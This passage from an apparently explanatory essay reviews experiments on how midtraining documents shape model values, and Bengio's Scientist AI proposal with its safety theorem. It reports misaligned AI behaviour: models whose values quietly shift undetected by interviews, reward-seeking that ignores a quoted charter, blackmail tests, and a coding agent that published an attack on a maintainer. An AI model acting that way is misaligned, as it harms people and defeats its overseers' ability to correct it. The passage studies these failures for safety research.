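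After midtraining, the models learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice. The researchers then tested them on cases where the approaches differed. As in the cheese experiment, the models' choices depended on the documents they had been trained on. GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time after training on documents about the charter, and chose profit 92% of the time after training on documents about profit.

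The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite approach. The share of charter choices fell from 90% to 13% in the first model, and the share of profit choices fell from 92% to 46% in the second. In conversation, the first model's answers still showed about as much knowledge and endorsement of the charter as before, so interviewing it about its values would not have revealed the change.

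The size of the effect is less surprising than the 2% suggests, because the other 98% of the examples gave no information about which approach was right. Suppose the charter motive leads to the profitable choice 10% of the time and the profit motive 90%. Each conflicting example then divides the odds in favour of the charter by nine, so two examples change the odds from 9 to 1 in favour to 9 to 1 against. In ordinary post-training, a few faulty graders could supply this kind of evidence.

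Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' influence. In a version of Gemma 4, the charter documents raised the rate of charter choices by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after GRPO without written reasoning. Following the charter and maximizing profit would have earned the same reward if done perfectly. The model probably shifted toward profit because finding the cheapest crew is easier than applying the charter's chain of rules and tie-breaks, and so earned reward more reliably. When the model could reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose profit.

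The documents also did not reliably teach rules that fine-tuning did not demonstrate. When fine-tuning covered five of the charter's seven clauses, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two in 53% of cases, up from 19% without the charter documents. Gemma 3 27B improved only from 26% to 37%. Removing worked examples of these two clauses from the documents reduced the benefit further.

These tasks are invented, mostly with one training run per condition, and the leading companies may have better training methods. But the results are consistent with a concern about the more realistic experiments, which test few kinds of misalignment. Kutasov and colleagues' main tests cover three scenarios, and recent Claude models no longer fail the blackmail test, so it can't measure further improvement. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) was still investigating such failures in frontier models from six companies,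 including its own. It also described a real incident in which an autonomous coding agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution.

The larger gap is that nobody in these studies midtrained a model on good values and then put it through long reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to prevent reward hacking where the training tasks encourage it. Tice and colleagues found that their documents did not prevent emergent misalignment after harmful fine-tuning.

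### A predictor that pursues nothing

Anthropic attributes the problem to models imitating AI characters, and its remedy is to give them better characters to imitate. Bengio aims to avoid imitation altogether. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a system that has intelligence but no goals and little ability to act, arguing that dangerous agency requires all three. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) summarises the aim as separating understanding from any preference about how the world turns out.

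The central component is the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, the organisation developing the proposal, gives an example in which the Predictor might return 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. An ordinary language model predicts words instead, so it learns to repeat falsehoods that people often repeat.

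The proposed training data therefore separate facts from claims. Measurements, proofs and the results of running code count as facts. Almost everything else is recorded as something a particular person or organisation said at a particular time. The Predictor has to infer whether each claim is true by finding the explanation that best accounts for all the records.

For example, suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working, and its manufacturer would advertise it as effective 95% of the time if it worked and 90% of the time if it didn't. The advertisement raises the probability that the drug works only to 51%. If an independent trial would report a benefit 80% of the time for a working drug and 5% of the time for a useless one, a positive result then raises the probability to 94%. These numbers are invented, but a system that weighed evidence this way could learn from advertising without learning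 to write it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also requires training to be "consequence-invariant". The developer may score a Predictor on how well it explains a fixed set of data, but not on what happens after anyone uses its predictions. This rules out rewards for pleasing users or achieving results in the world. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers if asked.

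Separate software decides whether to release an answer. It asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm H would be if the system released the answer or withheld it, and withholds the answer when

logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold) ≥ α

where α is a limit set by the developer and logit again stands for the log-odds. In LawZero's example, someone asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and the predicted chance of harm after an answer is 30%. If it would otherwise be 1%, the difference is about 3.7, and a limit of 1 would block the answer.

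### The safety argument and its weak points

The main result of 2026 is a theorem, which Bengio and colleagues published in July. It concerns harms that require many coordinated errors, such as steadily misleading people until they disable oversight. The theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

Possible Predictors fall into groups according to how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

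The proof takes only a few lines once these quantities are given, so the argument depends on whether both are small. For R, Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot that can harm its users only if the Predictor wrongly approves 10,000 messages. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent of each other, the share that made them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They acknowledge that the theorem does not assume independence, but the example depends heavily on it. A single blind spot, such as a failure to recognise gradual manipulation, could cause all 10,000 errors, and the share might then be close to 1%.

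For C, Bengio and colleagues argue that training does not favor dangerous Predictors because it never rewards consequences. A critic could reply that a capable system might still develop hidden goals as a by-product of learning to predict well. Bengio and colleagues answer that pursuing such a goal would require a rare pattern of errors, which would usually make the predictions worse. This is plausible for large, frequent errors, but a few well-placed ones might barely affect the training score. Nobody can currently calculate C or R. Searching trained Predictors for dangerous examples might refute the claim but could not confirm it.

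Training a model to predict accurately can give it an incentive to influence the events it predicts. LawZero compares this to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly to make it true. The proposed defence is to train only on data collected beforehand, so that no Predictor gains from changing the outcome. Developers may use later events to train a new model, but they must not choose between versions based on how their deployed predictions turned out. Commercial pressure would make that rule hard to keep, since companies normally drop products that customers dislike.

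Another difficulty is that most text consists of claims. The Predictor would see few confirmed facts outside science, so it might never learn to answer questions about truth in other areas. Bengio and colleagues would require it to consider whether each recorded claim is true. They expect one underlying fact to explain many records better than separate acts of imitation, but they treat this as an assumption that experiments must check.

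The Predictor might also contain information that its answers do not express. An additional component, the Explainer, would propose reasons in plain language, and the Predictor would estimate the probability of each. Misleading reasons should then conflict with the system's other predictions. Bengio and colleagues concede that this method can't reveal information the system cannot put into words.

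The guarantees also don't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes from limited data, or agents built around the Predictor. They rest on the assumption that a perfect Predictor would be safe with its release rule in place, which may not hold if many acceptable answers add up to a serious risk. The paper specifies what sorting facts from claims must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. The podcast host Robert Wiblin reports that the system could reuse much of current AI technology, but that full-scale training from scratch would be expensive and that LawZero has raised about $35 million.

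### What would still need reinforcement learning

Documents and explanations complement reinforcement learning because they influence which motive a model brings to a task, while reinforcement learning can improve skills that no document demonstrates. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents, advice and varied reinforcement learning tasks added up, and they say their methods are no substitute for good reinforcement learning. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) found that midtraining improved results on most of their alignment tests and often added to the gains from supervised fine-tuning.

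A developer might still use these methods in place of some safety rewards. Three million tokens of edited advice are easy to inspect, and supervised training on them gives the model no grader to exploit. However, Jagadeesh and colleagues obtained broad improvements by rewarding good traits directly, so rewards can also make good behaviour generalise. Researchers could test which method's effects are more durable by training the same model with each, at equal cost, and then exposing both versions to tasks that reward cheating.

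Scientist AI would replace reinforcement learning in the core system, because its safety argument fails if training rewards the system for the consequences of its outputs. It could also complement reinforcement learning by independently checking the actions of a conventionally trained agent. The developer would have to keep its assessments out of the agent's reward, or the agent could learn to exploit the Predictor's mistakes as it would those of any other grader.
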